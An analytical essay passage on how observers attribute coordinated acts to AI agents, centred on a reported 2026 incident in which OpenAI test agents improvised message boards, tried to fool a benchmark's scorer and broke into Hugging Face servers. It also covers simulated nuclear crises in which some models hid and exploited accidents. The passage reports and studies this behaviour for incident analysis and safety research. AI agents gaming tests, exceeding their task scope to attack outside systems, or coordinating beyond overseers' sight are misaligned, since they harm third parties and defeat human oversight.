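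Each inference depends on the experimenter having changed only one thing. A model might take "continuation" to mean that the partner will finish its work, which would add a practical difference. Perrault and Wilder also warn that rewording the task can change current models' behavior dramatically. But reading the models' stated reasons can't replace such experiments, because several of the changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

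### Who would have the data

An outside adversary would usually lack most of what these methods require:

| Method | What it requires | What an outsider would have |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a burst with the normal spread | The number of agents and a long record of daily counts | Usually only the acts aimed at the outsider |
| Rerunning agents with the same or different inputs | The model, the operator's instructions and the inputs | Perhaps the model, if it is publicly available |
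| Riedl's test | Every agent's choice in every round, the group's target, and preferably many similar groups | Almost none of it |
| Perrault and Wilder's designs | Control over rewards, publicity and what the agent learns about its partner | Control over its own copy of the model, but not over the agents it faces |

A company that runs a whole fleet of agents could collect nearly all of these records. If the agents belong to different companies, each company has records only of its own agents. The model's developer may then be the only party that can see all the records, and only if the agents run on its servers.

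### Whether acting alike is as good as being one

If copies reliably act alike, then for some purposes it makes no difference whether they are one actor or many. If 1,000 agents use the same trick against a company's server, the company has one weakness to fix, whether or not the agents share a plan. It can also learn a lot about the other 999 by studying one.

The difference matters when the company wants to threaten or bargain. Suppose that A and B are copies of one model, run by two unconnected firms, and both are probing the server. The company tells A that it will sue A's operator unless A stops, and A stops. B carries on because it hasn't received the threat. The threat has also made the two agents less alike, since it is now part of A's input but not of B's. Someone who commanded both agents could order B to stop as well, and if the agents could communicate, A could at least pass on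 the warning.

A promise made by one copy also doesn't bind another. If A promises to stay away for a month, B has not promised anything, and B's operator may have given it instructions that A has never seen. The company may correctly predict that B would make the same promise, but it would still have to ask. If the company treats B's next probe as a broken promise and retaliates, it punishes B's operator over a promise that operator never made, and the conflict could escalate.

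Copies might get around this by reasoning about each other. Each copy could treat its own decision as evidence of what the other will decide, and take both decisions into account when bargaining. Theories of rational choice differ on when this makes sense, and the evidence that current models do it is mixed. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, average agreement rose by less than two percentage points when the aim was to match and fell by two when the aim was to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. Perrault and Wilder told models that they would score the average result of many runs of the same situation, which should encourage copies to rely on one another. GPT-5.6 Sol became more selfish, but Claude Fable 5.1 began to favor its own copies.

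A threat to harm B might also influence A if A cares about B. But GPT-5.6 Sol treated a "continuation" and a "fork" differently, which suggests that the threat's effect could depend on which word the company used for B.

The company does have ways to reach all the copies. It can publish its threat where every agent will read it, and the copies may well respond alike because they share that input. Or it can ask the model's developer to retrain the model that every operator uses. That could affect all 1,000 agents, whereas each operator can restrain only its own. But the company would be wrong to retaliate against the developer as if it had commanded the agents, since the developer may never have wanted any of them to touch the server.

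## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: one attacker or hundreds of agents

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the preparations. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the break-ins the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators, who named the case Solar Sunrise, soon traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had coached them.

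The officials were right that the break-ins had a common origin, and Iraq was a reasonable suspect that month. But they mistook an arrangement among three young people for a possible military operation.

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but early accounts described them as one attacker. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had not meant the agents to reach the internet or one another.

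### Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company had locked the intruders out. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. The disclosure blamed an "autonomous agent framework" that had taken many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments). But it also referred to "the actor" and "the attacker", and supposed that this attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none.

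Hugging Face saw many machines but assumed that one attacker was directing them. That was reasonable, because hacking tools had nearly always had a person directing them. The company's only mistake was assuming that somebody wanted to hack it. It said it didn't know which model was involved, and it correctly guessed that the software resembled a tool for security research.

The disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity". The word "decoy" implies that the attacker planned to distract the defender. Some of the activity may have been planned that way, but hundreds of agents trying different things would also leave many traces unrelated to the real damage.

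The press simplified the story further. The headline of Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) mentions a single agent. Hugging Face's own descriptions also shifted towards a single agent as it learned more. It published a technical timeline on 27 July, when it knew that the models were OpenAI's. The link blog skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its description of the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the intrusion was, "from the agent's point of view", an attempt to cheat on a test.

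Hugging Face may have used "agent" to mean the whole system rather than one running copy of a model. If so, the singular was loose wording, not a sign of a false belief. The company's evidence could hardly have shown how many agents there were. It recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox, which could have come from one agent or from 700 agents taking about 25 actions each.

### What OpenAI knew

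OpenAI learned of its part in the attack almost by accident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later an alarm about something else led its staff to investigate the hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same incident.

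But some OpenAI employees had seen agents communicating weeks before. The August technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, an alarm led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had tampered with an internal system, and took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that a message board existed or what it meant.
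- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

This was the opposite error. OpenAI had designed the tests for agents that could not contact one another, and people who rely on that design will tend to treat each odd event as a separate malfunction. By 27 June the responders had evidence that the agents could contact one another, but they underestimated its importance.

Some OpenAI employees had seen the message board, and other people decided what to do about the tests. A critic who concludes that "OpenAI knew" combines the two groups, and so also makes the unitary-actor error about the company. OpenAI can still be answerable for what happened, just as a state can be answerable for officials who ignored their instructions.

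OpenAI's report describes many agents but calls them a "collective" that "successfully completed its objectives". This wording still treats them as a single, larger attacker. The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems, but most of their joint work was aimed at finding a general way to fool the test's scoring program, and outside investigators found that they still had none by 13 July.

### What the agents were doing

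Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software and a specific weakness in it to exploit. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, discovered that other agents were running at the same time, and on 8 July began leaving one another messages. Together they tried to find a way to make the scoring program accept a false solution. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold information about the scoring.

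| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the main message board | 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 |
| Agents that coordinated the attack, as an AI classifier picked them out | 11 |

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than about 6% of the agents used the board and no more than about 3.5% joined the attack. Saying that OpenAI's fleet attacked Hugging Face therefore overstates how united the fleet was. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

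One agent became an important organizer of the cheating projects. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board, and took over that agent's notes. During its active periods, it issued roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received an assignment from it, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

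These figures cover the whole effort to cheat, but this agent was not a primary coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other agents began directing the attack and giving each participant an area to work on.

Most agents seem to have joined without an assignment. The investigators had an AI read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 joined to get information about the scoring, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons. Only 25 joined because of an assignment or a division of labor.

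The agents also invented rules that let them claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. But one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work.

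### Which kind of conduct it was

No one at OpenAI ordered the attack. The agents' instructions limited them to the weakness they had been assigned, and the investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

The agents were already behaving similarly before they made contact. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Agents given these unsolved tasks faced the same obstacle, and nearly all of them were copies of one of two models. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

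Copies also invented the same things separately. The founder of the main message board didn't know that some agents had started another one about five hours earlier. Two agents came up with personal mailboxes within hours of each other, apparently without communicating about the idea.

Once the agents could communicate, they did most of their joint work by agreement. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents read the same messages, saw work that needed doing and took some of it, and few of them negotiated anything.

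This agreement involved some command, with organizers giving orders and recipients passing parts of them on. Recruiters pressed agents to join experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and one agent they asked reasoned that "we should obey collective". But the organizers had appointed themselves, and they seem to have had no way to punish an agent that refused.

Giving a fresh copy of the research model an impossible task and no message board would help show how much the communication added. The investigators couldn't run this test because OpenAI had restricted access to the model.

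### What the mistake about numbers cost

Describing the agents as one attacker probably did Hugging Face little harm. The company repaired the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, steps that work against one intruder or 700. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised defenders to look for machine accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". Many agents sharing an account would look much like that.

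The timeline was also roughly right about the motive. It described the agent as trying to cheat on a test, which nearly all the agents were trying to do.

The number matters more to someone who wants to stop such an attack by removing its leader. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents suddenly stopped running, including all 11 main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Up to 29% of all recorded actions came after the coordinators stopped, and by the 13th another agent was coordinating some of the work. The decline doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered, because many of the agents they led stopped at the same time.

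### How the agents explained one another

The agents also had to guess who was behind what they saw. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent reasoned that another "probably controls" a particular Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to get at hidden records. It decided that this was malicious and declined to take any part in the attack.

That looks like the unitary-actor error, since hundreds of agents took part in uploading such files, though the agent may have been right about the account it was looking at. The paraphrase doesn't show whether the agent attributed the whole attack to a single agent or only those uploads. The singular could also be the investigators' own wording. One ambiguous sentence is too little to show that language models tend to make this error.

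The agent that founded the board made an error closer to the opposite. Other agents began posting after they found its first message, but it concluded that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging" (also a paraphrase). It mistook the replies to its own message for a coincidence, or perhaps for the result of similar reasoning.

At first, the investigators also thought the agents' work was more planned than it was. The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the investigators thought it referred to a phase of some large joint project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of the agent that had founded the board. The agent had named itself after its task, which involved a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer.

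### Limits of the investigation

The agents left far too much text for three people to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million entries from the board. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to read most of it.

The model often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues worried that it might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", which would bias their findings towards the unitary-actor error. They also couldn't rule out that the model had lied. They searched the transcripts once for team structures and once for large joint projects, but didn't have time to read much of the output from either search.

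The estimate that one agent issued 10% of assignments combines two different criteria for what counts as an assignment. The transcripts come from agents that investigators had already connected to the message board or the attack, so they can't show how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved. OpenAI supplied the records and redacted some details, though the investigators thought the redactions were mostly unimportant to their conclusions.

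The finding that many agents cooperated is much better supported than the figures on who led whom. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had sent them, which showed that the messages came from many separate agents. They used AI for this check too, but to match text rather than to judge how well organized a group was.

The security blog breached.company, which had reported a single agent in July, later corrected itself, writing that "it was not one agent, and it was not a weekend". It said that four independent accounts agreed on the forensic evidence. But the accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI provided the evidence for the METR and Redwood investigation and then used that investigation in its own report. If OpenAI's records were wrong, both accounts would probably repeat the mistake.

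### Breaches at other companies

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also breached outside systems in 2026. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests. How suspicious it is that four competitors' models did this in one year depends on how often such tests go wrong.

Suppose each of the four companies runs 500 hacking tests a year. If one test in 500 leads to a breach, each company has a 63% chance of at least one breach in a year, and there is a 16% chance that all four have one, even if the breaches are independent. If one test in 5,000 leads to a breach, the chance that all four have one falls to about one in 12,000. An outsider who doesn't know the rate can't tell whether the timing needs a special explanation.

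If it does, a shared cause is a better first guess than contact. The companies train their models in similar ways, reward them for persistence and test the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. They may also hire the same contractor to build or run the tests. If the contractor's faulty setup caused the breaches, they should occur mostly among its clients, involve the same fault and stop once the contractor fixes it. Breaches at companies that never used the contractor would need another explanation.

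If a shared contractor ran different companies' models on the same system, the agents could also leave messages for one another there, as OpenAI's agents did. An investigator who found such a contractor would therefore still have to check for messages.

Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. This is weak evidence of contact between companies, because agents at OpenAI easily invented the same thing twice. A message that one company's model wrote and another company's model acted on would be far stronger evidence.

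Agents don't have to run at the same time to influence one another. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. The earlier agents had mostly stopped running a week before, and the two groups had made no plan together. An investigator who looked only for conversations would have missed the connection.

### What identifiers would reveal

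*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that the people and programs it deals with could use to look up information about it. With such identifiers, Hugging Face might have seen on 11 July that it was dealing with hundreds of agents from one operator, and called OpenAI that day. Instead, the two companies did not connect their investigations until 20 July.

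An identifier helps only if the agent can't discard it. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials at Hugging Face, so they could presumably also hide an identifier or use someone else's. The operator's network would have to attach the identifier to everything the agent sent out, and agents that escaped from the network might be able to send traffic without it.

Knowing the operator also doesn't reveal who ordered the act. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The name was consistent with an attack by OpenAI, an attack by someone who had first broken into OpenAI, or what really happened. Seven hundred identifiers from one company might even have strengthened the impression that the company was behind it.

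The agents ran into a similar problem on 13 July, when one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that others could check whether two messages came from the same author. At least 19 agents published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. A signature could show which agent had given an order, but not whether that agent had the authority to give it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

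To find out who ordered an act, an investigator needs the agent's instructions and the messages it later received. In the Hugging Face case, the investigator would find OpenAI's instructions to stay within the task, and then requests from other agents. But the operator holds these records, and a guilty operator could alter them. To guard against this, operators could deposit a digital fingerprint of each agent's instructions with a third party before the agent starts. Anyone could later check that the operator hadn't rewritten those instructions, although it might still have sent the agent others in secret.

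### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If the agents had run on a Chinese company's model, American officials might well have suspected the Chinese government, much as their predecessors suspected Iraq in 1998.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, it would let one government ask the other about an act before responding. But when the question is about an AI agent, the other government may answer honestly and still be wrong.

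If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company on 11 July and Beijing had asked about it the next day, Washington could truthfully have said that it hadn't ordered an attack. If Washington had then asked OpenAI, the company would probably have said that it knew of no involvement, because it didn't discover its part in the real incident until the 20th. If Washington had denied on the 12th that any American company was involved, it would have seemed to be lying eight days later. Similarly, after the Belgrade bombing, the early mistake about the outdated map gave people in China a reason to distrust the fuller explanation given later.

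A safer first reply would be that the government had ordered nothing, didn't know whether an American company was involved, and had told the companies to preserve their records. The two sides could then compare evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases by finding that they had the same credentials, which neither could have done alone. Governments could exchange such details through the channel, preferably in a form that didn't expose working passwords.

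Matching evidence like this can show whose agents were involved, but not what their operator told them to do. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators could examine that question because OpenAI let them read the agents' instructions and reasoning. Either government would be very unlikely to give the other's experts that much access to a leading AI company, and would almost certainly refuse if the agents belonged to an army or an intelligence service.

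The Hugging Face intrusion also gives a government that orders a break-in a more believable excuse. Before July 2026, few people would have believed that hundreds of agents had organized a break-in that nobody had ordered, but the government can now cite a documented case.

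## Experiments on how people and language models explain the acts of a group

Historians can rarely be sure what an adversary's leaders ordered, so they can't count how often observers were wrong about it. Psychologists can arrange an act themselves and then ask people to explain it.

### How people judge an ambiguous act

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, argued that adults assume by default that an act was intentional, and have to think harder to conclude it was an accident. In the first of three studies, participants read sentences that could describe an intentional act or an accident, such as "He set the house on fire", and chose an interpretation. The half who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts intentional.

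Offering people a choice between intention and accident reminds them that an act could be an accident, so in the second study Rosset asked participants to describe the acts in their own words. They tended to describe the acts as intentional, even those that are usually accidents, such as "She broke the vase". In the third study, some participants judged whether 12 acts were intentional and others judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional acts. Rosset took this as a sign that the group had thought harder about those acts, but this evidence is rather indirect, since people remember sentences for many reasons.

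Other researchers have had mixed results with time pressure. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that people in a hurry were no more likely to judge an act intentional. Participants were also faster and more consistent when they judged an act unintentional, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this judgment takes extra work. Eisenkoeck (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, reproduced Rosset's time-pressure result but found no support for the other predictions of her theory.

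Rosset's sentences also have no right answer, because they describe invented events, such as someone setting a house on fire. They can show that people prefer one interpretation, but not that people are mistaken. The preference may come partly from grammar, since people tend to see the subject of a sentence as acting more intentionally than the object.

Two experiments avoided both problems by showing volunteers videos of a finger going down on a key. The researchers had told them that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a mechanism underneath pulled the finger down. In fact, the mechanism pulled it down every time. Participants called the movement intentional in about 62% of trials in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Random guessing would give 50%, so they leaned towards intention by 11 or 12 percentage points. Some participants also had to memorize digits while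 they watched. If recognizing an accident takes spare mental effort, this should have increased the lean, but it made no clear difference.

Tidoni, Merritt and Adeyemi (2025) used a similar pulling device in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, and their participants reported different strategies for judging whether a movement was intentional. The bias also varies with schizotypal thinking, a trait in healthy people that includes unusual beliefs and perceptions. A sample's average may therefore poorly predict what a particular defense minister will conclude.

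### From one person to a group

Even a reliable bias towards seeing intention would explain only part of the unitary-actor error. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers were right that the Soviet crew had fired on purpose but wrong that Moscow had ordered it. Someone watching a finger press a key has to judge only whether the act was deliberate, not who ordered it.

In *How People Explain Actions Performed by Groups and Individuals* (2002), Matthew O'Laughlin and Bertram Malle distinguished two ways of explaining a deliberate act. One cites the actors' reasons, as in "the farmers blocked the road because they wanted a better price for milk." The other cites the background that gave them those reasons, as in "farm incomes had been falling for years." Participants used more background explanations for a collection of people who had each done the same thing than for a single person.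 When the group had acted jointly, they relied more on reasons again.

People seem to explain a team's actions roughly as they would a person's, but they explain a crowd's differently, so they don't automatically treat a crowd as one mind. But O'Laughlin and Malle's participants knew which kind of group they were explaining. A government that sees five border incidents in a day has to guess whether the five units involved acted jointly. If it wrongly guesses that they did, it will probably start looking for their common goal.

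In *The Perception of the Other in International Relations* (2003), Emanuele Castano, Simona Sacchi and Peter Gries found that seeing a foreign group as a single entity made an enemy seem worse and a friend seem better. This suggests that seeing a group as unified strengthens an existing hostile image but doesn't create hostility by itself.

People who read more intention into ambiguous events also tend to endorse more conspiracy theories. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some observers readily go from believing that someone intended an event to believing that a group planned it together.

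### Students and officials

Psychologists often recruit students, who differ from officials. In the first finger experiment, participants were 20 years old on average, and most took part for course credit. The second experiment recruited people online, with an average age of 35, and found nearly the same lean towards seeing intention. The lean therefore isn't limited to students, but neither experiment tested people who run a country.

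Officials know more about their adversaries, have staff to check facts, and usually have hours instead of seconds to make a judgment, which might reduce the error. But an official may also have built a career on a theory of the adversary, as James Angleton did at the CIA, and so have a stake in the answer that a student in an experiment lacks.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume, which gives some reassurance that findings from ordinary people also apply to elites. But the treatments covered many political questions, so they don't measure how often elites mistake several actors for one.

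People tend to see a simple movement as intentional regardless of what they know about the person's state of mind, but they consider context when they judge something more abstract. Officials mostly judge abstract things, such as whether an incident was a provocation, so the bias may be weaker in their judgments than in the finger experiments.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

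On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it would do and separately chose what it would actually do. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with sanctions, border raids and nuclear threats in between. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved.

Payne also simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level act, the software sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. The probability was 5, 10 or 15% for a low, medium or high assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident could represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorized act. The model whose act was replaced was told about the accident, but its rival saw only the more aggressive act.

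Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the affected model to consider telling its rival, but no model did so. Some decided to exploit the confusion instead. Gemini reasoned that an accident had probably convinced its opponent that it was more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to keep its gains. Gemini thereby made the accident part of a policy, somewhat as Khomeini made the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran an act of state by endorsing it.

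Payne reports that the rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. For example, after Claude had an accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias" and made unreliable announcements. After another accident, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone further than it announced on four of five recent turns, and cited this as proof that Claude would break international norms.

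Two quotations are weak evidence about 46 accidents. Payne doesn't count how many of the rivals considered the possibility of an accident, or compare their explanations with what they wrote after deliberate acts of the same size. He has put the code and results online, so someone else could count them.

Gemini was also almost certainly right about most of what it described. Even at the highest accident rate, 15% per turn, the chance of four or more accidents in those five turns would be about 0.2%, so Claude must have chosen at least some of the escalations. Payne found that in the middle and upper parts of the ladder, Claude went beyond its announcements 60 to 70% of the time.

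Whether a rival should suspect an accident depends on how often the other side surprises people on purpose. Suppose that accidents affect 10% of a country's acts. If its leader deliberately exceeds his announcements 65% of the time, then about 95% of the acts that exceed them are ones he meant to be that aggressive:

0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10) ≈ 0.95

If the leader deliberately exceeds them only 5% of the time, about two-thirds of such acts are accidents:

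(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.66

A model that always blames its opponent would do very well against the first leader and badly against the second. Payne mentions an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put language models and national security experts through the same simulated U.S.-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If newer models still have that weakness, they may blame both leaders equally.

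### What the rivals had read

The models' explanations may also have come from the records that Payne's software gave them. Each model received a list of its rival's last five moves, showing what the rival "Signaled" and what it "Chose". The software marked large gaps between the two as a "major escalation" and kept the worst ones in a second list of "significant past deceptions". Each model saw only its rival's final act, so an accident would appear in the first list as a choice and, if it was large enough, in the second as a deception. A model that called the accident deliberate could have been relying on these records.

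The background briefings also encouraged the models to see the enemy's acts as deliberate aggression. One side's intelligence assessment described the enemy leader as erratic and given to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. When GPT-5.2 described Gemini in almost the same words, it was partly repeating its briefing. A model that accepts such a briefing starts by considering deliberate aggression likely, and usually still does after seeing the evidence.

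A model that had suffered an accident knew that accidents happened, so it should have considered that its opponent might have had one too. Kennedy likewise had reason to wonder about the Soviet missile, because he knew about Captain Maultsby's lost plane. But Payne doesn't make clear whether the rules told every model that its rival's acts might be accidental. If a model didn't know this was possible, its failure to consider it would show ignorance of the rules rather than bias.

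Even a writer with full information can easily describe an accident as a choice. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of limited strikes, respectively, and accidents escalated both to all-out nuclear war. Payne explains this in the main text but writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war. Payne designed the accident rule, so this was presumably just loose wording.

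The games also produced an example of the opposite error. In a game it lost decisively, GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced, and concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would see its choices or "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway". Payne thinks Claude went further on purpose. If so, GPT-5.2 mistook a deliberate policy for a loss of control.

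The models' forecasts don't suggest a shared tendency to expect aggression either. Payne scored acts on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude was off by only six.

The biggest limitation is that one model made all the decisions for each country. There were no generals who could disobey orders, and no factions, allies or rival militias. The games therefore provide some evidence about whether a model recognizes another model's accident, but not about whether it mistakes several actors for one.

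### Bias, labels and action

Suppose an AI agent guarding a company's servers reads the logs of an intrusion by 700 agents and concludes that their operator attacked the company. The guarding agent might have a general tendency to see a single plan behind many acts, or it might have read a log with the operator's name on every line. Security software often groups events by account or network address, so 700 agents using one account can look like one user even before a model interprets the logs.

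The words used in incident reports can have a similar effect. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that they use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behavior and its effects, without implying intent. Readers who have seen this explanation can understand the word as intended. But if a log entry used "colluding" in this sense to describe high prices set by two pricing programs that had never communicated, an agent that read only the entry could conclude that the programs had made an agreement.

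Researchers could separate the two causes by changing the labels. They could give a model the same log with the operator's name on every line, with a different code for each agent, or with no names at all. If it blames the operator only when the name is there, better logs would do more good than retraining the model. (The name is still real evidence that the agents had something in common, so the model should raise its estimate of a common origin somewhat when it sees one.)

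A model's beliefs also don't determine what it will do. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognized that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral and then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes, because it thought backing down would look weak to other countries. The agent at OpenAI that thought another agent was behind malicious uploads declined to join in. A researcher who saw only these decisions could easily have misjudged the beliefs behind them.

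Perrault and Wilder similarly complain that commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion often failed to distinguish between the motives the agents might have had for cooperating. The public evidence would have made those motives hard to tell apart.

How much a misreading matters depends partly on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organization governs all the agents, settings where several organizations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first setting, an agent that receives five strange requests can ask an operator who has all the records. In an open environment, the requests may come from strangers who are hostile, badly coordinated or affected by the same software bug, and there may be nobody to ask. The agent could then mistake clumsiness for hostility, and its counterparts could respond in kind. This reasoning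 suggests where the error would do the most harm, but not how often models make it.

### A test with known answers

To find out whether a model has the bias, a researcher needs incidents whose cause is known. One way to get them is to put five AI agents in an isolated computing environment, where each could try to log in to a server that isn't part of its task. The researcher would produce attempts on the server in four ways:

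- *Commanded*: a controller orders all five agents to try the server.
- *Agreed*: there is no controller, but the agents can exchange messages and decide to do it together.
- *Correlated*: the agents have no contact, but they run on the same model and all read the same notice, which mentions that the server holds useful files.
- *Independent*: the agents run on unrelated models, with different tasks and inputs and no contact. The researcher repeats the run until all five happen to try the server within ten minutes.

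The last condition would take many runs, and the researcher would have to check that the models behave independently, since models from different companies often make the same choices.

The model being tested, the observer, would then receive the times, network addresses and failed logins that a victim would have. It would have to give a probability for each of the four causes. The researcher would tell it that the causes are equally common in the test, so that their frequency in the real world couldn't justify a high estimate.

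Some records should be identical across the four conditions, such as a record that shows only five failed logins in ten minutes. If the researcher includes that record equally often from each condition, it contains no information about the cause, and the right answer is 25% for each cause. An observer that assigns 60% to a command has the bias, even if a command was the true cause in that case.

A common way to score such answers is the *Brier score*. For each cause, take the difference between the observer's probability and the truth (1 for the real cause and 0 for the others), square it, and add up the four results. Lower is better, and an observer gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. Suppose that one observer always gives 60% to commanded conduct, 20% to agreed, 15% to correlated and 5% to independent, while another gives 25% to each:

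| True cause | Score of the observer that favors a command | Score of the even-handed observer |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Agreed | 1.025 | 0.75 |
| Correlated | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| Independent | 1.325 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.925 | 0.75 |

If the researcher had tested only commanded attacks, the first observer would have looked much better. People who see plots everywhere will likewise look better to anyone who collects only cases of real plots.

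The Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error. An observer that reversed those numbers, giving 5% to a command and 60% to independent acts, would also average 0.925. So the researcher should compare the average probability for a command with the true share of commanded cases. The first observer is 35 percentage points too high, which is the unitary-actor error, and the reversed one is 20 points too low. Adding the probabilities for commanded and agreed conduct gives a separate measure for coordination, for which the first observer gives 80% when the true share is 50%.

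The test also needs records that contain clues, such as a captured message or a division of labor. Otherwise an observer could get a decent score by answering 25% every time without reading the records. The researcher can calculate the right answer for such a record by counting how often each condition produces the clue. If a division of labor appears in 40% of commanded runs, 40% of agreed runs, 15% of correlated runs and 5% of independent runs, the observer should answer 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%.

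Several variations would make the results more informative:

- Describe the five agents as belonging to the observer's own side in some runs and to an adversary in others. Jervis's claim is that outsiders see more central control than insiders do, so the gap between the two answers matters as much as either one.
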